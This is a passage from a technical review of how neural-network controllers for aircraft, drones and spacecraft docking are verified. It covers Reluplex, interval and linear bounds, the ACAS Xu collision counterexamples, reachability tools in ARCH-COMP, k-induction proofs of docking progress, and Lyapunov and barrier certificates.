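m′ = −K·m + correction + model error

This has the same form as the docking equation. Raguse and colleagues do not prove a bound on m, but m is bounded if the model error is, because the limits on the estimates and the control surfaces also limit the correction. This bound applies to the departure from the expected behaviour, not from the guidance command.

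Their filter also allows for disturbances that its model leaves out, such as the deputy's leaking thruster. An observer estimates the total disturbance from the drone's motion, and the filter keeps a safety margin only for the possible error in that estimate. The error eventually falls to at most the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain, so for a constant leak it would shrink to zero.

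Raguse and colleagues trained the network with PPO for 130 million timesteps and demonstrated it in one simulated flight with turns, a climb and a change of speed. The baseline alone tracked the pitch target poorly and exceeded the bank limit. With the learned correction, hedging and the filter, the drone tracked its targets closely except when doing so would have taken it past its limits. Without hedging, the estimates grew until they reached their bounds.

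The demonstration supports the use of hedging but provides weaker evidence that learning helps. The study plots the errors without tabulating them, and it does not test a conventional adaptive controller, the obvious alternative to the network.

### Whether to learn the whole controller

Raguse and colleagues argue against learning the main controller when a good model exists, because engineers can use the model to design a stable controller directly. Their argument is in one respect stronger for DRL, because a network that trains in simulation needs a model anyway. The lack of a model is therefore rarely a reason to choose DRL.

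A simulator can include delays, lookup tables and sudden changes that are hard to handle in a conventional design, and a network can train on all of them without anyone simplifying the equations. Training a network may also save engineers some of the work of designing gains for many flight conditions, but they have to design a reward and choose the training conditions instead.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compared carefully tuned learned and conventional controllers on a quadrotor with a fixed arm. The conventional controller had smaller errors once the motion settled, so it was better for slow tasks, while the learned one was better during fast manoeuvres. The study also found that comparisons can mislead if one controller has an advantage the other lacks. The extra filter in the F-18 tests may have been such an advantage.

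The re-entry results were similar, in that the PID controller typically had smaller errors but the network had fewer large ones. They are also the best evidence here for learning the whole controller, since the network alone succeeded more often than the hybrid in all three training runs. But it did so within the range of conditions the designers had chosen to test. When the networks were trained only under normal conditions, a different starting attitude made the network alone less reliable than the hybrids.

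The choice therefore depends largely on how well the baseline handles the hardest conditions. If engineers can show that it is stable in those conditions, a tightly limited correction can improve performance without losing the assurance of stability. If the baseline fails, as the PID controller did with slow flaps, a network needs enough authority to override it, and the bound on its correction is no longer strong evidence of safety.

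## Checking a neural controller by mathematical proof

A network with enough authority to override a failing conventional controller can also do serious harm, so engineers need evidence about the network itself. Simulated test flights provide this evidence only for the states they visit. A verifier is a program that either proves that the network has a given property for every state in a region or finds a state for which the property fails.

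### How a verifier works

Engineers write the property as a precondition P, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which the network's output must satisfy for those inputs. In docking, P might be that the deputy is 5 to 10 m above the chief and approaching it at 0.25 to 0.3 m/s, which is over the speed limit. Q might be that the thrust along the x axis is not negative, so the deputy does not accelerate towards the chief.

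The verifier then searches for an exception. If N(x) is the network's output for the input x, it looks for an x such that

P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false

Any such x is a counterexample, a specific state that engineers can simulate and study. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property. Mandal and colleagues use the standard names for these outcomes, SAT (satisfiable) for a counterexample and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) for a proof. The verifier can also run out of time before reaching either result.

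Most verifiers work best on networks whose neurons use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. If P and Q are also linear, the search becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The original docking controllers used tanh, a smooth curve that no finite set of straight pieces matches exactly.

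Proof is difficult because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons to consider. Two hidden layers of 20 neurons allow about a trillion patterns, and 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always find one or rule one out quickly. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

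NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The Reluplex algorithm first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and solves only the linear part of the problem. It then repairs any input-output pairs that violate the ReLU function. It considers a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when these repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

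### Passing an interval through a network

Verifiers can avoid many cases by computing bounds. The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y = h₁ + h₂

If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and adding these intervals gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. But y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation does not rule this out because it treats the two neurons as independent.

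The range from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output but also some values that cannot occur. It is enough to prove that y is at most 3, but not that y is at most 1.5, although that is true. It doesn't provide a counterexample either.

One remedy is to split the input range. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range for y, so combining the two gives the exact answer. Splitting also helps the search described above because it fixes each neuron as active or inactive. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, as does the number of cells in a shield.

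Another remedy is to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, straight lines bound the two neurons from above:

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When we add them, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which is exact. Linear bounds are rarely exact for larger networks, but they are usually much tighter than plain intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds and splits the problem where they are too loose. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists it among the best performers in the annual competition for network verifiers, along with Marabou, which Mandal and colleagues used for docking.

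### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

Much of this field grew up around ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers computed a very large table of the best advice for each situation. They used dynamic programming, which works through a mathematical model of the encounter instead of learning by trial and error.

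Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in about one-thousandth of the memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. The networks were trained on a finished table rather than by DRL, but a verifier needs only the weights, so the lessons also apply to networks trained by DRL.

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advisory.

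These are open-loop properties, meaning they concern a single output of a network. A proof that the network commands a turn does not show that the turn comes early enough, or that the network will not reverse it a second later. To know whether the aircraft will collide, we also need to know how they move and what the network commands next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

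They also rounded the positions, speeds and heading before passing them to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in one cell of this grid then receive the same advisory, which a program can find by running the network once. This method works for a network of any size or type if it has few inputs.

Their search runs backwards from the collisions:

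1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, compute the states one second earlier from which an advisory would lead into it.
3. Keep only the states in which the networks actually give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. The search found one within a minute. The same starting state also led to a near collision when Bak and Tran replayed it without rounding, so the original networks were unsafe too.

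In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In a second, more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, where its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

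Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter, under the same ideal conditions. The simulations found some collisions but missed those at higher speeds.

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe encounters per 1.5 million simulations | 17 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in an unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
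| Fastest own aircraft in an unsafe case from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The starting states were spread evenly over the whole operating range, so these are not collision rates for real traffic. Such systems are usually judged by whether they reduce collisions overall, and a system can do that while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The backward search did produce a proof for a narrower range of speeds. If the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter ends in a near collision. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version of the system with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to use that version.

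The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they get 2,400 feet closer in that time. The near-collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The networks were an early prototype, so these results do not show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. ACAS Xu remains a standard test case. The European aviation regulator, EASA, made it one of three use cases in a research project on approving machine learning.

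### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. Forward analysis begins with the set of starting states. At each step, it bounds the commands the network could output anywhere in the set, and bounds the states those commands could lead to. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe over the period analyzed. If one of the sets lies entirely within the goal, every trajectory reaches the goal.

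The trouble is that each step begins from the over-approximation of the previous one. The speed controller from the previous section shows how quickly the errors can grow. It corrects a tenth of the speed error every second, so the error shrinks to 90% of its value at each step:

next error = error + command, where command = −0.1 × error

If the error starts between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, the command lies between −0.01 and 0.01 m/s. Adding the two intervals gives a range of −0.11 to 0.11 m/s, but the true range has shrunk to −0.09 to 0.09 m/s. The calculation does not account for a positive error always coming with a negative command, just as it did not account for the link between the two neurons. After 40 steps, the computed range is about ±4.5 m/s, while the true range is about ±0.0015 m/s.

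Good tools keep this link by expressing the command as a function of the state, with a small allowance for what the function misses. If the command is −0.1 × error, give or take 0.001 m/s, the computed range settles at ±0.01 m/s instead of growing. But with a neural network, the allowance depends on the size of the set. Over a larger set, more neurons could be either active or inactive, which loosens the bounds on the command and makes the next set larger.

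Backward analysis starts from the unsafe or goal states and works backward. To prove safety, it over-approximates the set of states that could lead to an unsafe state and checks that this larger set contains no starting state. To prove that the vehicle reaches its goal, it needs an under-approximation, which contains only states that certainly lead to the goal. Errors accumulate in backward analysis too.

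Splitting the starting set reduces the error but takes more computation. Analysing several steps together preserves the links between them but also takes a lot of computation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines these methods with backward analysis and random testing. On an emergency braking task with simulated camera images, this combination settled every case, including the 38% of the state space that the best earlier verifier had left open.

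### Why reachability failed on docking

Mandal and colleagues tried three forms of reachability analysis on the docking problem, and none produced a guarantee. With the forward method, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. With the backward method, they struggled to find a large enough set of earlier states at each step.

In their third attempt, they divided the state space into a grid, with positions up to 10 m from the chief and velocities up to 1.6 m/s along each axis. They used Marabou to check whether the deputy could get from one cell to another in one step, and drew an arrow between the two cells if it could. If the arrows never form a cycle and never lead out of the grid, the deputy cannot keep moving between cells forever, so it must reach the docking region.

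A deputy that stays in the same cell for more than one step creates an arrow from the cell to itself, which is a cycle. Mandal and colleagues dealt with this by choosing cells in which at least one component of the velocity never changes sign. A deputy that keeps moving in one direction must eventually leave such a cell, so they could ignore these arrows. Where the velocity changes sign, they made the cells so narrow that the deputy would leave within a step.

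When Mandal and colleagues divided the cells further, they found longer and longer cycles, and every cell had a path that led out of the grid. An arrow means only that some state in one cell leads to some state in the next. The next arrow may start from a different state in that cell, so a path of arrows may not match any real flight.

One path from their analysis moves much faster than a real deputy could. It first approaches the chief, then moves away along the y axis. In five one-second steps, it passes from a cell that ends 2.3 m from the chief along that axis to one that begins at 8.6 m. The cells on the way allow speeds of at most 0.09 m/s in that direction, so a real deputy would need over a minute to cover the distance. The path crosses a whole cell at every step because the grid does not record where in a cell the deputy arrived, and a deputy just short of a boundary can cross it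 in one step.

Smaller cells reduce these jumps, but some states are always close to a boundary. Mandal and colleagues thought that further refinement might eventually work but judged it too complex. They had more success with certificates and k-induction. A certificate is a function of the state whose values prove that the controller is safe and reaches its goal, while k-induction proves a property over k consecutive steps from any state.

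### The docking benchmark in competition

Other research groups have failed too. ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verification tools, includes a version of the docking problem that requires only a proof that the deputy obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report that it "remain[s] unsolved one more year". The table shows how three of the tools did on the flight-related tasks with a single network.

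| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | proved in 5 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | proved only for a much smaller starting set |
| Airplane | 12 | violation found in 7 s | violation found in 6 s | violation found in 2 s |
| Docking | 4 | undecided after 95 s | no result listed | proved only for half the starting speeds |

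There is no docking result for a fourth tool, immrax, either. Docking has the fewest state variables and the simplest equations of motion in the table, so the size of the vehicle model does not explain why it is hard.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which contains square roots because it compares a speed with a distance, but this may be only part of the reason. Mandal and colleagues replaced both square roots with linear expressions in 400 directions, which changes the speed and distance by at most 0.003%. CORA also had the more basic problem that its computed set of reachable states grew out of control, even though its simulated flights looked stable.

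The narrow margin at the start, 0.007 m/s in the worst corner, probably matters too. An error of 0.1 N in the thrust bound changes the computed speed by 0.008 m/s within one second, more than the whole margin. With half the starting speeds, and so a much wider margin, JuliaReach completed the proof in 7 seconds.

Simulations suggest that the controller also obeys the limit from the full starting region, but nobody in the competition has proved it. Results for a different docking controller do not prove it for this one. For example, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this benchmark's equations of motion but analyses a conventional linear controller with a neural network correction.

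### What a proof assumes

A closed-loop proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and small changes to the model can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP's pendulum task, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a controller that updates continuously, and it found a violation in that version of the task.

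The result of a collision avoidance task in the same competition depends just as much on the pilot. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below. When the system tells the pilot to stop descending or to climb, the pilot may accelerate upwards at between a quarter and a third of g. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the encounter safe if the pilot always accelerates at the middle of that range, but found a collision if the pilot always makes the worst choice.

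Engineers can account for such uncertainty by proving the property for every disturbance within a stated limit, but this makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder. Idealised assumptions weaken a proof more than a counterexample. If two aircraft collide even with perfect sensors and immediate responses, the design has a fault that needs fixing, but aircraft proven not to collide under those conditions could still collide when the pilot reacts late.

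Most closed-loop proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact state. A real deputy estimates its position and speed from sensors, and the network may respond to a slightly wrong estimate with a different command. If the estimation error has a known limit, the verifier can check every estimate within that limit.

Controllers that rely on camera images are harder to verify, because no simple formula relates the vehicle's state to the image. Akinwande and colleagues therefore train a second network to generate the images the controller would see in each state. This network also takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, so that a proof covers a known range of conditions. The guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera would record.

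Finally, the proof has to match the arithmetic of the flight computer. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds after every operation. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore produce slightly different commands from the same weights.

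The verifier may also use rounded arithmetic, and Bak and Tran warn that this can make a proof invalid. Akinwande and colleagues recheck suspected violations in higher precision, which guards against false alarms but not false proofs. For a thrust command, engineers can require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. This is harder for a system like ACAS Xu, which picks the advisory with the best score. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change the advisory, for example from a left turn to a right turn.

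## Designing the training so that the controller can be verified

Engineers can make a controller easier to verify by choosing its network, observations and reward with the proof in mind before training starts. This approach is called design for verification. Mandal and colleagues tried it on the docking problem in *Safe and Reliable Training*. They wanted to prove the liveness property that their reachability analysis had failed to prove, that the deputy eventually reaches the chief.

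Verification began with the original docking controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It was slow and found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest, 0.74 m from the chief and 24 cm outside the docking region. The controller steers it steadily away and turns it round only after many steps. The deputy may still dock after such a loop, but a proof that relies on regular progress fails.

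### Proving that the deputy makes progress

The usual way to prove that a process ends is to find a ranking function, which gives every state a number that cannot fall below some floor, and show that the number drops by at least a fixed amount at each step. If a deputy starts 10 m away and gets at least 1 cm closer every second, it must arrive within 1,000 seconds. Without a minimum drop, a deputy could cover 1 m, then 0.5 m, then 0.25 m and so on, getting closer every second but never covering more than 2 m in total.

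The obvious ranking function, distance to the chief, does not fall at every step. A deputy drifting away at 0.2 m/s needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop and another 2.4 seconds to return to where it started braking. The proof therefore has to compare states several steps apart.

K-induction examines k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state, so its result does not depend on how the deputy spacecraft reached that state. The result applies again from wherever the deputy is k steps later, provided that the proof covers that state too. Bounded model checking, a related method, also examines k steps, but only from the starting states, so it cannot rule out a failure at step k + 1.

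The verifier examines k steps by chaining together k copies of the network, with the equations of motion between them. These equations are linear for a fixed timestep. A network with two layers of 20 neurons needs 480 neurons for 12 steps, while the original network would need 6,144. Most of the docking controllers that Mandal and colleagues simulated took 50 steps or more to dock, so verifying a whole approach this way would be much harder.

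They measured progress with two sums:

D = |x| + |y|

V = |x′| + |y′|

D is called the Manhattan distance, because it is the distance a taxi would drive on a grid of streets. V does the same for the velocity. Neither contains a square root, so a verifier for piecewise linear functions can handle both exactly. The property is that after k steps

Dₖ < D₀ − ε or Vₖ < V₀ − ε

where ε is a fixed positive number. The second option allows for a deputy that is still moving away but slowing down.

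If this holds from every state, the Manhattan distance must fall at some point. Suppose it never falls from one step to the next. Then Dₖ is never below D₀, which rules out the first option, so V must fall by more than ε. The property also holds from the resulting state, so V must fall by more than ε again, and so on. If V starts at 0.1 m/s and ε is 0.01 m/s, ten such falls would take V below zero, which is impossible because V is a sum of absolute values.

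In the looping counterexample, the deputy starts with almost no speed, so it can barely slow down. To satisfy the property, it would have to get closer within k steps, but it moves away.

### Four changes to the training

Mandal and colleagues then redesigned the training in four ways, changing the regions, the observations, the reward and the network.

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 150 m | up to 5 m |
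| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Observations | position, velocity, speed, speed limit | position, velocity |
| Reward for getting closer | based on straight-line distance | based on Manhattan distance |
| Hidden layers | two of 256 tanh neurons | two of 20 ReLU neurons |

The shorter starting distance makes the task simpler, and the paper describes scaling it back up as ongoing work. The smaller docking radius gives the network practice inside the goal region used in the proof, a square with sides of 0.7 m. A training episode ends when the deputy docks, so a network trained with a radius of 0.5 m gets no practice inside that circle, and the square just fits within it. With a radius of 0.25 m, the deputy has to keep flying after it enters the square.

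They removed the speed and the speed limit from the observations because both contain square roots, and because they expected the network to learn fewer irregular paths if it could not react to the limit directly. In principle, the network can still compute both from position and velocity. It loses little within 5 m of the chief, where the limit only varies between 0.20 and 0.21 m/s. At 150 m the limit is 0.51 m/s, so a controller for the full approach would have to learn how it changes. In a companion paper, Mandal and colleagues note that further training can reintroduce the limit.

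The new distance reward matches the property they wanted to prove. If d is the Manhattan distance after a step and d_prev the distance before it, the reward for that step is

2 × (2^(−d/5) − 2^(−d_prev/5)) + 2 × (2^(−d/0.5) − 2^(−d_prev/0.5))

The second half increases the reward for the last part of the approach. Flying from 5 m to the chief earns about 3 in total, including 1.13 for the last half metre. With the first half alone, the total would be 1, including only 0.13 for the last half metre. According to the companion paper, this was meant to bring the deputy close to the goal and discourage spirals.

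Mandal and colleagues attribute the straighter paths in large part to the new reward. However, a deputy that loops away from the chief regains on its return the reward it lost on the way out, so the new reward penalizes a loop only through the discounting of later rewards. The other changes may have helped too, but the study does not test them separately.

The network was made smaller to shorten verification, and 20 neurons per layer were still enough to learn the task. ReLU activations replaced tanh to suit the verifier, Marabou. The redesigned controller flew almost straight to the chief from the same starting state as the looping counterexample.

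### The proof, region by region

The proof covers positions up to 25 m from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided this region into 25 subregions by position and ran the same procedure on each:

1. Start with k = 1.
2. Ask Marabou for a state in the subregion from which neither D nor V falls by more than ε after k steps.
3. If Marabou shows that there is no such state, the property holds throughout the subregion, and the search ends.
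4. If it finds one, increase k by 1 and ask again, up to k = 20.
5. If the search times out, split the subregion and start again on each part. The limit was about 1.4 hours for each value of k.

Splitting a region makes each query smaller and relaxes the requirement, because only states in the same subregion have to make progress after the same number of steps, k. If one state makes progress after 3 steps but not after 8, and another after 8 but not after 3, neither value works for a subregion that contains both. If the states are in separate subregions, each subregion can have its own k.

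The procedure ended with 71 subregions, and the property held in all of them.

| | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Time per subregion (s) | 0.02 | 1.76 | 194 | 4,296 |

The times add up to about 3.8 hours, and the slowest subregion accounts for nearly a third of that. Engineers would have to repeat the work whenever they retrained the network.

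Subregions close to the chief needed more splitting and took longer to verify, while Marabou verified some distant ones without splitting. This is convenient because the proof extends to 25 m along each axis, whereas every training episode started within 5 m of the chief. A proof depends on the network's weights and the equations of motion, so it can cover states that the network never visited in training.

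The companion paper describes a similar pattern in earlier attempts at k-induction. Counterexamples typically occurred in a cone where the deputy was much closer to the chief along one axis than along the other. The use of Manhattan distance may partly explain this. If a deputy moves from 4 m away on the x axis to a point with x = 3 m and y = 1.2 m, its straight-line distance falls from 4 m to 3.2 m, but its Manhattan distance rises from 4 m to 4.2 m. Near an axis, even a slightly curved approach can therefore increase the Manhattan distance while the deputy gets closer to the chief.

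As a check, Mandal and colleagues simulated trajectories from random states, and the property held in all of them. This makes an error in how they set up the proof less likely.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows only that the Manhattan distance falls at some step, perhaps by a millimetre. The deputy could then move away again, so the proof does not show that it docks.

If ε is small, a deputy can satisfy this property without ever docking. For example, it could circle the chief once a minute on an ellipse aligned with the two axes, 0.75 m away at its closest and 1.5 m at its farthest, flying fastest where it is closest and slowest where it is farthest. From any point on the ellipse, either D or V would be lower at some step within the next ten seconds. The deputy would need only about a fifth of the available thrust and would never exceed 0.16 m/s, which is within the speed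 limit.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a second property. If the Manhattan distance falls in one step, then for some k it must also fall by more than ε:

if D₁ < D₀, then Dₖ < D₀ − ε for some k

The ellipse would violate this, because a deputy that has almost reached its closest point can get only slightly closer. They left the proof of this property to future work.

Even together, the two properties as written would not guarantee docking. The second applies only after a step that brings the deputy closer, and it does not limit how far the deputy can drift away before its next approach. A deputy could get 20 cm closer, drift back 20 cm while slowing down, and start again. The drift would satisfy the first property, because V falls, and the approach would satisfy both. A complete proof needs either a limit on the drift or a single quantity that keeps falling until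 the deputy docks.

The property does not enforce the speed limit, because a deputy can keep accelerating as it gets closer. At full thrust from 25 m away, it would make progress at every step and reach the chief at about 2 m/s, ten times the limit. The reward penalised speeding, but the proof does not show that the penalty worked.

The argument about V also requires the deputy to stay in the region where the property holds, because it applies the property repeatedly. Some trajectories leave that region. For example, a deputy 10 cm inside the 25 m boundary and moving outwards at 0.2 m/s needs 24 cm to stop, so no controller could keep it inside. The velocity bounds also exclude some permitted states. At 20 m, the speed limit allows 0.24 m/s along one axis, but the proof covers only speeds up to 0.2 m/s. To close this gap, engineers would have to prove that trajectories from the intended starting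 states never leave the region.

The property is also false for every k when the deputy is at rest at the chief's position, because D and V are both zero there and neither can fall. The proof presumably excludes the docking region, but this is not stated in the study.

The study also does not report ε, which determines how long the deputy might take to get closer. If ε were 0.001 m/s and V started at 0.4 m/s, the proof would allow up to 400 rounds of up to 12 steps each, or 80 minutes with one-second steps, before the deputy had to get closer. The real controller is probably far quicker, but the proof does not guarantee it.

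### The attempt with polar coordinates

Before they settled on Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried to describe the deputy's position by its straight-line distance r from the chief and the angle θ from the x axis. The square root then disappears from the property, which becomes

rₖ < r₀ − ε or r′ₖ < r′₀ − ε

where r′ is the rate at which the distance changes. This is simpler than the Manhattan version and closer to what engineers care about, because r is the actual distance.

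Training a network on polar coordinates was possible but required adjusting the learning rate and the order and scaling of the observations. The network still commanded thrust along x and y because the spacecraft had not changed.

The equations of motion were the real obstacle. Mandal and colleagues found no published closed-form solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations in polar coordinates, so they converted the existing solution with

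x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ, r = √(x² + y²), θ = arctan(y/x)

In simulation, the polar controller behaved much like the original one. But every step of the motion now involved the square roots and trigonometric functions. Even nearly straight-line motion is complicated in polar coordinates. As a deputy coasts past the chief, its x and y coordinates each change at a nearly constant rate, but r falls and then rises, and θ changes fastest at the closest point.

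Replacing these functions with piecewise linear bounds, using a tool called OVERT, produced a result that was too complex to verify. Manhattan distance measures distance less faithfully, but it leaves the equations of motion linear, and the verifier has to apply those equations once per step.

### What simplification costs

Some of the changes probably made the controller better as well as easier to verify. Flying off when the chief is less than a metre away wastes time and fuel, so an engineer would want to remove that loop anyway. But Mandal and colleagues do not compare the two controllers' docking rates, fuel use or speed violations, so the study does not show whether the simplification made any of these worse.

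The clearest loss is that the new training covers only the last 5 m and leaves out the long approach. A spacecraft could use another controller for the long approach, but engineers would then have to show that this first controller always brings the deputy to a state from which the second one works.

Using Manhattan distance in the reward also changed which paths it favours. A deputy at x = 3 m and y = 3 m can fly 4.2 m diagonally to the chief, or 3 m along one axis and then 3 m along the other. Its Manhattan distance falls steadily on both routes, so the distance reward does not favour the shorter one. The fuel penalty may favour it, but only indirectly.

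A property chosen because it is easy to prove can also rule out sensible behaviour. If the docking port were on the far side of the chief, the deputy would have to fly round to it, and its distance from the chief might not fall for several minutes. A controller trained to get closer every few seconds would be unsuitable for that mission. Engineers could instead define progress along the planned route, but this would make the ranking function more complicated.

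Small networks are not necessarily less safe than large ones. Several small networks in the companion paper's simulations usually broke a safety rule, but the paper later uses certificates to prove both docking and safety for controllers with two layers of 20 neurons. How a small network is trained therefore seems to matter more than its size, at least this close to the chief.

Some kinds of proof can also handle larger networks. The controller in JuliaReach's partial docking proof has two tanh layers of 256 neurons. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes another tool that accepts tanh. The tool approximates each layer with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. Its bounds are often tighter than those of other methods, but they can take a lot of computation.

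Engineers can also avoid verifying the network. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a family of linear controllers is safe. A shield based on this family then constrains the network during training and after deployment, like the filters described earlier.

A more radical option is to change the type of controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses one that divides the state space into a finite number of boxes and issues a fixed command in each. It learns by gradient descent like an ordinary network, but runs as a circuit of small lookup tables. A verifier can find the exact command for each box without bounding any neuron's output, much as Bak and Tran did by rounding the inputs of ACAS Xu.

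Kresse and colleagues report that such controllers perform about as well as conventional networks on some difficult simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid robot. However, the thrust can jump when the deputy crosses from one box to the next, and the verifier still has to over-approximate the motion between commands.

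## Training a controller together with a proof of its behaviour

The k-induction proof did not show whether the deputy ever docks. One way to prove that it does is to find a quantity that decreases at every step until docking. Engineers can train a second neural network, called the certificate, to compute this quantity while training the controller to keep it decreasing. The certificate is as opaque as the controller, but this doesn't matter because a verifier only has to check a few inequalities about the certificate's values.

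### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Earlier, a Lyapunov function bounded a speed error. Such a function can also prove that a vehicle reaches its goal, if the function's value V is lowest at the goal and falls by enough at every step. For docking, V has to include velocity as well as position. A deputy drifting away from its goal keeps moving away while it brakes, so V falls only if the loss of speed outweighs the extra distance.

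A barrier function helps to prove that the controller's own commands are safe. Its value is above some threshold in every unsafe state and below it in every starting state, and no step may take it from below to above. The value can otherwise rise and fall freely. The filters described earlier instead use barrier constraints to correct commands in flight.

The simplest barrier function for the docking speed limit is the deputy's speed minus the limit, with a threshold of zero. Mandal and colleagues set out the corresponding check for their verifier, Marabou, which is that a deputy within the limit now must still be within it one step later. This requires the controller to brake whenever the deputy is heading for the chief at exactly the limit, even in states that the deputy would never reach. A learned barrier function can leave these states out of the proof by placing them above the threshold,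 but the verifier then has to show that the deputy never enters them.

### Three conditions

A reach-while-avoid certificate does both jobs with one function. It needs two levels, β and a higher one α, and a minimum fall ε greater than zero. If x⁺ is the state one step after x under the controller, the conditions are:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x.
2. V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal set with V(x) ≤ β.
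3. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

The value of V starts at or below β and falls at each step, so condition 2 applies again at the next step. The vehicle never reaches an unsafe state, because V is at least α in every unsafe state. If V has a lowest value ψ, it cannot keep falling forever, so the vehicle must enter the goal set within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

The guarantee ends when the vehicle reaches the goal set, because condition 2 does not apply inside it. The vehicle could then leave the set and do anything. This hardly matters for docking, because the manoeuvre is over on arrival, but a drone that has to hover needs a stronger condition.

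Condition 2 concerns a single step, which keeps the verifier's task small. The controllers that Mandal and colleagues certified have two layers of 20 neurons each, and their certificates have two layers of 30 each. Checking one step involves one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, a total of 160 neurons, compared with 480 for the 12-step k-induction query.

### An example in one dimension

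Suppose a vehicle on a straight track is x metres from its target, and the controller moves it a fifth of the way there at each step, so the next value of x is x⁺ = 0.8x. The vehicle starts up to 4 m from the target on either side, and the goal is to get within 0.5 m. Any distance of 6 m or more is unsafe.

The distance |x| is a certificate with β = 4 and α = 6. Outside the goal, |x| is more than 0.5, so each step reduces it by more than 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With ε = 0.1 and a lowest value of 0, the vehicle must arrive within 4/0.1 = 40 steps. Even from the furthest starting point, it needs only 10. The bound is loose because it assumes the smallest possible decrease at every step.

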